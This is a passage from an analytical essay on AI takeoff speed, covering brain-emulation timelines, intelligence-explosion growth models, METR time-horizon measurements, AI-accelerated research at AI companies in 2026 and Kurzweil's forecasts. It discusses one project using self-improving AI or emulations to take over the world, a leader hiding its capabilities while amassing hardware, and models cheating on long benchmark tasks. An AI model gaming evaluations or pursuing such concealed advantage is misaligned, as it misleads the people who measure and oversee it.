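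How abrupt the change would be depends on which of the three technologies matures last. If it is computing, people would get years of warning. The economist James Miller described this case in a guest post for a 2008 blog debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. A group with $300 million might rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours and prove that an emulation works. The emulation might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. It would be commercially useless, but everyone could see that falling computer prices would soon make it useful. Miller expected governments to respond with an expensive race.

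If scanning is the last technology to mature, cheap computers and tested cell models will already exist when the first complete human scan is made, and its owner could run thousands of copies almost at once. Outsiders would still have some notice, because they could watch scanning progress from small brains to large ones. The surprise would be greatest if the cell models came last. Laboratories might have stored human scans and plenty of computing power, but still lack one piece of biology. Nobody can measure progress towards an unknown fact, and once someone found it, the stored scans might become working minds within months.

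For similar reasons, Hanson opposed any attempt to delay uploading. While a ban held up the research, computers would keep getting cheaper, making the eventual transition more sudden and more unequal. The first few people uploaded could fill most of the jobs before anyone else had a chance. The AI industry has since spent enormous sums on computing for reasons unrelated to brains, so a lack of computing power is now less likely to be what holds up uploading.

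### "Emulations Go Foom" and Shulman's reply

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI project could improve its system so fast that it took over the world, an event they called "foom". In his post "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson considered the same question for brain copying. He expected a sudden change for the world but no single winner.

In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups try to emulate a brain once a project with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, because the prize is worth trillions. Most fail within a decade. Eventually one produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, and investors pour money into rival groups. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought the leader would be little more than a year ahead. The leader would then try to cut costs. Hanson expected easy savings of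 several orders of magnitude, followed by a long series of small improvements.

As soon as emulations cost less than a skilled worker's wages, some project would start selling them, even at the risk of leaking its secrets. Customers and regulators would take months or years to adjust. Growth would then speed up throughout the economy, and the leading country might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but not more so.

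Carl Shulman replied that the best use for emulated engineers might be inside the project that made them. Let s be the knowledge the project has built up, measured in years of research, and h the amount of hardware it has. Let e be the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as s rises. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Suppose, for example, that e = ks for some constant k. Then knowledge grows exponentially and doubles every (ln 2)/(kh) years. With ten times the hardware, a project that had doubled its knowledge once a year would double it about every five weeks. Each doubling takes longer than the last if e rises more slowly than s, and less time if e rises faster.

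Shulman concluded that a leader in brain emulation should acquire as much hardware as possible before selling anything. A government could take over a large part of its country's server farms. A private firm might raise money secretly by selling music, games and books that its emulations had made. He also thought copies of one carefully chosen, loyal person would cooperate better than any human organisation. Hanson doubted this, pointing out that twins fight.

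Hanson's main answer was that Shulman had made an economic mistake. A leader that uses an emulated engineer for its own work gives up the rent it could have charged for that engineer, and that lost rent is a real cost. He added that profiting from emulations doesn't make their owner especially good at finding cheaper ones, and that anyone with money can pay for research. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that a rival that has to hire humans gets less research for its money than a leader that can run its own emulations cheaply.

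Shulman is right about the period when only the leader has emulated engineers, but Hanson is right about what happens once they are for sale, because rivals can then hire them too. Their disagreement is therefore about how long a leader could keep its method secret and resist the revenue from selling. We can't determine this from Shulman's equation, nor can we determine how quickly e rises with s, which the explosion depends on.

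### Copying without understanding

Yudkowsky raised a different objection. He thought people might copy a brain without understanding how it worked, but anyone who could make the copy thousands of times cheaper without driving it insane would know enough to improve it as well. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed, so engineers could remove some, check whether the emulation was still sane, and try again.

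This works only if they have a sane emulation to start with. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain works with a view to AI safety, doubts that anyone could get that far without understanding the brain. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he is pessimistic about creating a program that is a gigantic list of neurons, with the properties of each and the type of every synapse. He thinks it is achievable to create a program that looks more like ordinary machine-learning code, with learning algorithms that people can read and one person's memories and habits loaded from a scan.

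One of his examples is the release of milk during breastfeeding. Every few minutes, a group of cells in the hypothalamus fires together and sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. No synapses or electrical junctions link the cells, so a wiring diagram wouldn't show how they synchronize. Researchers took decades to build a model that reproduced the pulses, and published it in 2008. In the model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as inputs, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue.

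Other cells respond over long periods. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will learn to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes a few minutes or a few days later. A new taste sets off two molecular changes in one part of the cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes later, and one wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. Researchers who tested those neurons for a few seconds at a time would miss these changes. Many neurons also have receptors that start long chains of reactions inside the cell. These reactions can alter which genes the cell uses, or how its synapses change during learning.

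Even tiny circuits have proved difficult to understand. Byrnes quotes a history of neuroscience on the thirty or so neurons that drive rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. Scientists have known for decades how these neurons are connected, but they still can't fully explain what the circuit does. The same neuron can behave differently in different lobsters.

Byrnes argues from these cases that understanding a brain makes errors in a copy easier to find. The lobster and oxytocin researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce, so they could tell when a model was wrong. A team that copies a brain without understanding it can't check most of the parts this way. When the finished emulation misbehaves, the team won't know whether the synapse strengths are wrong, a chemical was left out, or the scan missed something. Understanding the brain might not even take longer than copying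 it without understanding. Byrnes thinks the brain can't have more than a few thousand working circuits, because only about 20,000 genes build the entire body. A team copying the brain may have just as many odd kinds of cell and synapse to catalogue.

Hanson gives a general argument that a brain can be copied without being understood. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, he says that because evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, the features that carry signals should be largely isolated from everything else that goes on in a cell. Otherwise, the brain would be full of interference. He concludes that a modeller can ignore most of a cell's physical detail.

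Hanson made a similar case in *Reply to Jones on Ems*. Jones had argued that engineers deliberately separate a computer's software from its hardware, but that the brain has no such separation because nobody designed it. He also argued that thinking physically alters synapses, and that these changes depend on molecules that behave partly at random. Hanson replied that evolution does produce modular designs, such as organs, that engineers already make chips with reconfigurable circuits, and that randomness is easy to imitate. He added that if molecular complexity ruled out emulation, it would also rule out artificial replacements for other organs, which doctors already use.

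These are good answers to Jones, but they don't fully answer Byrnes's examples, which mostly concern signals rather than interference. Oxytocin that leaks out of a dendrite carries information, and so does a molecular change that lasts eight hours. Hanson may well be right that the relevant features are a tiny fraction of everything in a cell, but they could still be too numerous or too obscure to find without knowing what they are for. The 2008 oxytocin model gives both Hanson and Byrnes some support. It reproduced the pulses without tracking every molecule, as Hanson would expect, but working out what the model had to include took decades.

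Hanson writes that scientists will understand how brain cells handle signals "within a millennium at the most". He is probably right, given that much time. But the longer they take, the more slowly ordinary AI must develop for emulation to come first.

### Would a copied brain want anything?

Mandelbaum, a philosopher, draws his best evidence from biology. He asks whether copying a person's connectome would also copy their psychology, and points out that the connectome, a map of the brain's wiring, leaves out substances such as serotonin and dopamine. These can switch a whole circuit on or off, or change its rhythm. In the nervous system of one well-studied worm, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make someone sleepy, excited or calm within minutes, probably without changing the wiring.

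This is a strong argument against relying on the connectome alone, but a weaker one against Hanson, who asks for chemical detail in the scans and a model of every cell type. Mandelbaum answers that each extra level of detail adds more to measure and understand, which removes some of what made emulation look easier than AI.

He also considers the possibility that no program could be conscious, however detailed. The philosopher Ned Block holds that consciousness may depend on the particular biology of the brain. One of his arguments draws on an experiment in which people glimpse twelve letters in three rows. They can name only three or four letters in total, but if the experimenter picks a row afterwards, they can name three or four from that row, whichever it is. Block takes this to mean that people consciously see all twelve letters, even though they can report only a few. If so, being conscious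 of something requires more than having the information available for use, which is the sort of thing a program could copy. Other researchers dispute this reading, and Mandelbaum claims only that Block's theory has not been ruled out.

Mandelbaum then argues that an unconscious upload might be useless as a worker. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so uploads without feelings might have no desires, and would then do nothing. They would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control.

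This last step is hard to accept because an accurate emulation produces the same outputs as the original brain. For an ambitious lawyer's brain, those outputs include getting up and drafting contracts. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the copy has to act as if it feels, because it has to act like the original. If it sits idle, the modellers have left out some physical cause of the lawyer's behaviour, and they again face the problem of detail.

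### Brain-inspired AI before any upload

Brain research could also help AI companies build strong AI before anyone copies a human brain. A team that can copy a whole brain could almost certainly copy a small piece of one some years earlier. It might learn, for example, how the cortex stores a new fact after seeing it once, while other regions were still not understood. That would be of little use to anyone who wanted to be uploaded, but an AI company could use it in its next model right away.

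The danger is greatest if Byrnes is right that uploading requires understanding. The kind of upload he favors combines readable learning algorithms with one person's scanned memories. Anyone with the algorithms could leave out the memories and train a new mind from scratch. They could also give it ten times as many cortical neurons, or replace its human drives with a desire to raise a company's share price. Byrnes thinks that if uploads arrived before other brain-like AI, they would keep their lead for a couple of years at most. He would rather have a copy that nobody could understand or modify, since people could run it safely, but he doesn't believe there is a practical way to make one.

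Machine learning offers a way around some of the missing biology. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes recording a laboratory mouse with cameras and sensors, then training an artificial network to make a virtual mouse behave exactly as the real one does. A second network would then learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. This might produce a convincing virtual mouse with very little neuroscience. But the more a project relies on training to fill gaps, the less its product is a copy of any particular brain, and the more it resembles the AI that companies already build.

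## The case for a sudden jump through self-improving AI

Drexler thought AI could do a growing share of AI research within an ordinary process of building and testing. Others expect this process to speed itself up at some point, taking AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or even days.

In I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, each machine designs a better one. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

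His argument gives a good reason to think that improvement would continue without human designers, but it doesn't show that improvement would be fast. For a machine twice as good at design, the next improvement might be four times as hard to make. Whether improvement speeds up or peters out depends on which grows faster, the machine's ability or the difficulty of improving it further.

### Yudkowsky's loop and Hanson's thousands of insights

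In a 2008 debate with Hanson, later published, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect AI to improve quickly. Evolution produced human brains, and people used them to develop farming, writing and science, but none of these inventions changed the brain's design. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be different, because each improvement would make it better at finding more. Yudkowsky thought this process would either stall quickly or accelerate sharply, because steady growth at a speed people could follow would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate.

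He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each layer slightly raised the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produced. Any reaction died away while that average was below one, but at 1.0006 the reaction doubled every two minutes. The builders added layers at a steady pace, yet the pile's behaviour changed completely once the average passed one.

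Hanson replied that tools often help to improve other tools, but these cycles usually run out of easy improvements. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He imagined a company called UberTool that keeps a set of these tools to itself, uses them to improve one another, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. An investor would want strong evidence before believing in that plan, and Hanson asked why anyone should demand less evidence for a small AI project with the same plan.

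Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

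Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his self-improvement loop was too weak. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document, but the idea for the next invention still has to come from an unimproved human brain. This is a fair answer, so we can learn little from Engelbart's case about machines that can have the ideas themselves.

Hanson's point about small insights has held up better. Large language models did need an enormous number of separate pieces of knowledge, which a large community produced. But developers collected them by training on what millions of people had written, so one company can now hold most of them in a single model. That removes one obstacle to a runaway lead. Other obstacles on Hanson's list remain, such as how easily rivals copy one another, and several companies now have models of similar ability.

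### How fast the loop would run

Shulman's equation for a project run by emulated researchers did not specify how much each year of research would add to their output. Later writers measure this with r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. Quality here means the amount of useful work that a fixed stock of computers can do, so a program that needs half as much computing for the same job is twice as good.

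Let S be software quality and R the research done so far. In suitable units, S = R^r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

dR/dt = R^r

Doubling S requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the time this takes is proportional to R^(1−r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last. That factor is 0.71 when r is 2, exactly 1 when r is 1, and 1.35 when r is 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, the next few go as follows:

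| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | 119 |

If r is 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that an infinite number of them would fit into 41 months. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, unlike Kurzweil's exponential curves. Real software would hit some limit first, and r would presumably fall as researchers used up the best ideas. But even if the explosion stopped after five doublings, the software would be 32 times better in under three years. If r is 0.7, the software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

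The model also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that steady growth would require a fine balance. In the long run, growth explodes if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, but over a few doublings, values near 1 produce similar growth. Five doublings take 53 months when r is 1.1 and 70 months when it is 0.9, and someone living through either would probably call the growth steady.

Nobody knows r well. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that it would be between 0.4 and 3.6 at the start of full automation, with a middle estimate of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 89 percent as long as the last, so progress accelerates gently. At 0.4, progress would slow rapidly, and at 3.6 it would accelerate faster than in the table. Work inside Anthropic in 2026 might have narrowed the range, but the company withheld the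 estimates of algorithmic progress that outsiders would need to calculate r.

Limited computing power makes an explosion less likely, because researchers have to test their ideas and AI experiments use a lot of computing. Suppose that research output is proportional to the square root of labour times computing for experiments. If AI multiplies the labour by 100 and the computers stay the same, research goes only 10 times faster. In the model, dR/dt becomes R^(r/2), so when r is 2, R doubles every year instead of exploding.

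Better software might loosen this limit, since a more efficient training method lets the same computers run more experiments. But that won't help if researchers can learn what they need only from models close to the size of the best ones, because those experiments need more computing as the best models grow. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined data from four AI companies. In their basic model, companies could substitute labour for computing fairly easily. But when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found that extra labour would soon be of little use without more computing.

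Experiments also take time. If a quarter of each research cycle is spent waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten, then by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast AI researchers can speed up the cycle at most fourfold.

### Slow takeoff and slow adoption

*Takeoff Speeds* (2018), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent growth, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. In a fast takeoff, output might double in a year without any comparable warning.

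Christiano expected a slow takeoff because many people are trying to build useful AI, so someone will probably have a somewhat worse system that can double world output in four years before anyone has one that can double it in a year. Yudkowsky had pointed to human evolution as a counterexample. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and are made of much the same parts, yet only humans built civilisations. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI companies have been selecting for usefulness, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain.

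This argument is persuasive for products that companies sell, but less so if a company keeps its best AI for its own research, as Shulman thought the leader in brain emulation should. The AI could then improve smoothly for years without adding much to world output, and everyone else would see a fast takeoff when the company began to sell it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that change will be gradual even if AI improves quickly. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that developers build with them, and adoption, which they expect to take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for many years, because they first had to reorganise their buildings and work to suit them. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

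Their argument is strong for hospitals and government offices. But an AI company can give its own researchers a new model on the day it finishes training, so the loop that Good described could run inside a few such companies. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI also has to learn from the outside world, which limits how fast it can improve. Self-driving cars, for example, needed years of driving on real roads to become safe. But this limit applies least to work done on computers, which includes much of AI research.

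These arguments concern different kinds of sudden change. AI ability might leap far above its earlier trend in one step, or it might grow smoothly but very fast, with each model only somewhat better than the last. In either case, the effects on the rest of society might or might not be sudden, because they depend on what companies release and who uses it.

### The length of task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of AI progress. Its staff hire skilled programmers and other specialists to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then give the same tasks to AI models. The results fit a curve of roughly this form, where p is a model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t:

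p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h, which METR calls the 50 percent time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

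METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, or grew about 3.6-fold a year, and doubled every 130.8 days for models since 2023, or grew about 7-fold a year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave rough doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. He had thought 2025 might bring a much larger leap because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Progress did speed up, but he saw no very large jumps.

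So the trend got steeper without breaking. The steeper slope is only weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, since reinforcement learning could explain it. Companies spent little on reinforcement learning at first, so they could multiply that spending quickly, but they can't do so for long once it takes up a large share of their computing.

METR also checked whether a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, would fit the data better than an exponential. For models up to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better. This counts against an explosion having begun by then, but it doesn't test Good's argument, because AI did little of the research behind those models.

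The most dramatic recent measurement came in early 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At face value, the horizon had doubled in roughly 60 days. However, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress and the high end an enormous leap, so we can't tell from this measurement whether there was a jump.

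METR was running out of tasks the best models couldn't do. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Long tasks also give models more chances to cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

Two re-analyses from late 2026 help show which parts of METR's trend are reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI models does not rise evenly with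 the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model family improved at a constant rate, its horizon would grow faster over the easier range, so a change in the trend's slope does not necessarily reflect a change in underlying progress.

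*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's attempt to catch up, with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

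These weaknesses matter for the feedback loop because choosing what to work on is a large part of research. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

Company records also suggest that the tests overstate what the models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's work with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a self-contained test, and the people doing it have background knowledge that METR's hired testers lack. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which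 is harder to explain by a constant gap between tests and real work.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

A more direct test of Good's argument is whether AI speeds up AI research. Sarma and colleagues call this speedup the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities, and note that AI companies are best placed to track it.

Programming has changed most. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers merged roughly the same amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024. The amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude writes much of this code, while the engineer directs and reviews. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly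 overstates the productivity gain, since more lines of code don't necessarily mean better code.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate used an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably helped to start it.

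The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval implies. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The public also can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Hanson had listed such leaks among the things that keep a leader from getting far ahead.

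If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing for training. If each used to provide half, and computing still grows at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double total progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. With the equal weights used in the model above, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

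Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The threshold is progress that, plausibly because of AI, is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July.

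A doubling of speed is still some way from an explosion, which requires the speed-up itself to keep growing as the models improve. A large one-off gain from new tools could double the speed even with r well below 1, and progress would then slow again as ideas became harder to find. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, whereas in Good's argument machines would do this work without people.

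The same data give the best available test of whether general ability has jumped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that progress follows an increasingly steep line when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The public models alone could suggest that progress kept its old pace apart from one large step, at Claude Mythos. That apparent step came partly from what Anthropic chose to release, so people outside a laboratory can experience a jump that those inside saw coming for months.

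### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is the strongest candidate for a real jump. In mid-2025, AI matched the world's best secondary-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open research problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, followed on 20 November. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, credits it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models. The proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and mathematicians had not finished checking it by early December, according to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

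AI had a part in nearly all of the year's major solutions. Techno | Phil | oSoph quotes djbinder's count that 95 of the top 300 open problems were solved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI. At the old rate, the last six months' progress would have taken about 25 years.

Many mathematicians were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought one October result "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. His reaction fits Hanson's view of where ability comes from, since the model had combined pieces of knowledge that people had already worked out, after being trained on more of them than any person could read.

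But AI could suddenly start solving many open problems even if its ability rises steadily. People have already solved the easier problems, so many of the open ones are slightly too hard for even the best human mathematicians. If AI starts at level 0 on a scale of difficulty and rises one level a month, and people have solved nearly everything below level 50, AI will solve almost nothing new for four years. Then it will pass level 50 and solve hundreds of problems within a few months.

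The way companies ran the models also made the flood of results more sudden. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. At that price, a company can try every well-known problem at once and publish all the results on the same day. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved about 63 percent of the 372 problems with reported results, or roughly 6 percent of the total, and solved special cases of another 27 percent of the 372. These results look much more like those of a system that has just become able to solve some of a large set of problems than one that can solve them all.

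If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, it is harder to explain this way. Generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, so the problem was well beyond the human frontier. AI went from school competitions to that proof in about 16 months. We have no scale for the difficulty of unsolved problems, so we can't say whether ability jumped at some point or only rose very steeply. In either case, AI improved much faster at mathematics than on the broad index, where Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of progress in one.

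Mathematics is also a field where sudden progress should be easiest. A proof needs no laboratory, customers or regulator, and 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with complete proofs that a computer could check. Training works well under these conditions, and the kinds of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe rarely arise. AI research shares some of these advantages, but its experiments need scarce computing power and its goals are harder to specify. A leap in mathematics is therefore only modest evidence that a general intelligence explosion is near.

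Across all the fields measured, the record fits fast growth that has recently sped up better than it fits a single jump in ability. In that respect, Christiano's view has held up better than Yudkowsky's so far. But Yudkowsky's central idea remains largely untested, because it concerns what happens once AI does the research without people.

The effects on the wider world have been slower still. Shortly after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. One of them is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which is central to signal processing, but the improvement is so tiny that he didn't expect anyone to use it soon. He had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them, but that could take a long time with 372 papers to read. The world economy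 was still growing by only a few percent a year, far below the 19 percent that would mark the start of Christiano's slow takeoff.

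## Kurzweil's case for 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil expects AI to become far more capable than people are today, but he thinks people will keep up by connecting their brains to it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) dated the singularity to 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. He bases them mainly on the falling price of computing. That price has fallen enormously since 2005, but far more slowly than the 2045 date requires.

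### The law of accelerating returns

Under the law of accelerating returns, each generation of technology helps build the next. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop. As computing gets cheaper and more useful, people spend more on improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

Each way of building computers eventually reaches its limits. Kurzweil calls each one a "paradigm" and expects researchers to find a new one as the old one nears its limits. He counts five in computing so far: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and computing to keep improving without it.

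Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line. His line curves upwards because the doubling time shrank. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

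Kurzweil also claimed more broadly that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the century. If the rate rose smoothly instead, the total would be about 14,800. The difference hardly matters, because nobody knows how to measure a year of progress. Anyone can check the price of computing, so the chart is much better evidence than the broader claim.

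### How much computing a brain needs

To turn the chart into dates, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he extrapolates from three small parts of the nervous system that researchers had already imitated in software:

- The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that matching the image processing in part of the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as that tissue, which gives about 10^14 for the whole brain.
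- Lloyd Watts, who built working models of the hearing system, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10^14.
- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. With 10^11 neurons, the brain would need 10^15.

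Kurzweil settled on 10^16 calculations per second to be safe. This figure is for a "functional" equivalent, a program that does what each brain region does without imitating every cell. Copying a particular person might take a model of each neuron and its parts. To estimate the computation this would need, he multiplies 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and assumes that each connection resets in five milliseconds, so it can act 200 times a second. That makes roughly 10^16 signals per second, or 10^19 calculations per second at 1,000 calculations per signal.

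The lower figure is based on the assumption that the rest of the brain is about as easy to imitate as the parts that handle sight, hearing and movement. Those were the best-understood parts, and nobody knew whether planning or language would take more computation. But at the rate of doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001, even a figure a thousand times higher would delay the hardware by only about ten years.

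### The route to 2029

In 2005 a personal computer could do more than 10^9 calculations per second. Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2025, and he described two ways to get there sooner. Chips designed for one kind of calculation could do a thousand times more calculations per dollar than general-purpose chips, which would save about eight years. Using idle computers over the internet could multiply the available computing power by another 100 to 1,000. He therefore expected brain-level hardware for $1,000 by about 2020. He thought the software would take "about a decade longer", so he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

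Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, by working out what each region does and writing programs that do the same. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his reasons for expecting this to happen in time. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and researchers were quickly turning new data into working models. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never converts any of this into a number of years. Twice as much data about the brain doesn't mean twice as much understanding of it. The extra decade for software was therefore a guess, and the 2029 date depends on it.

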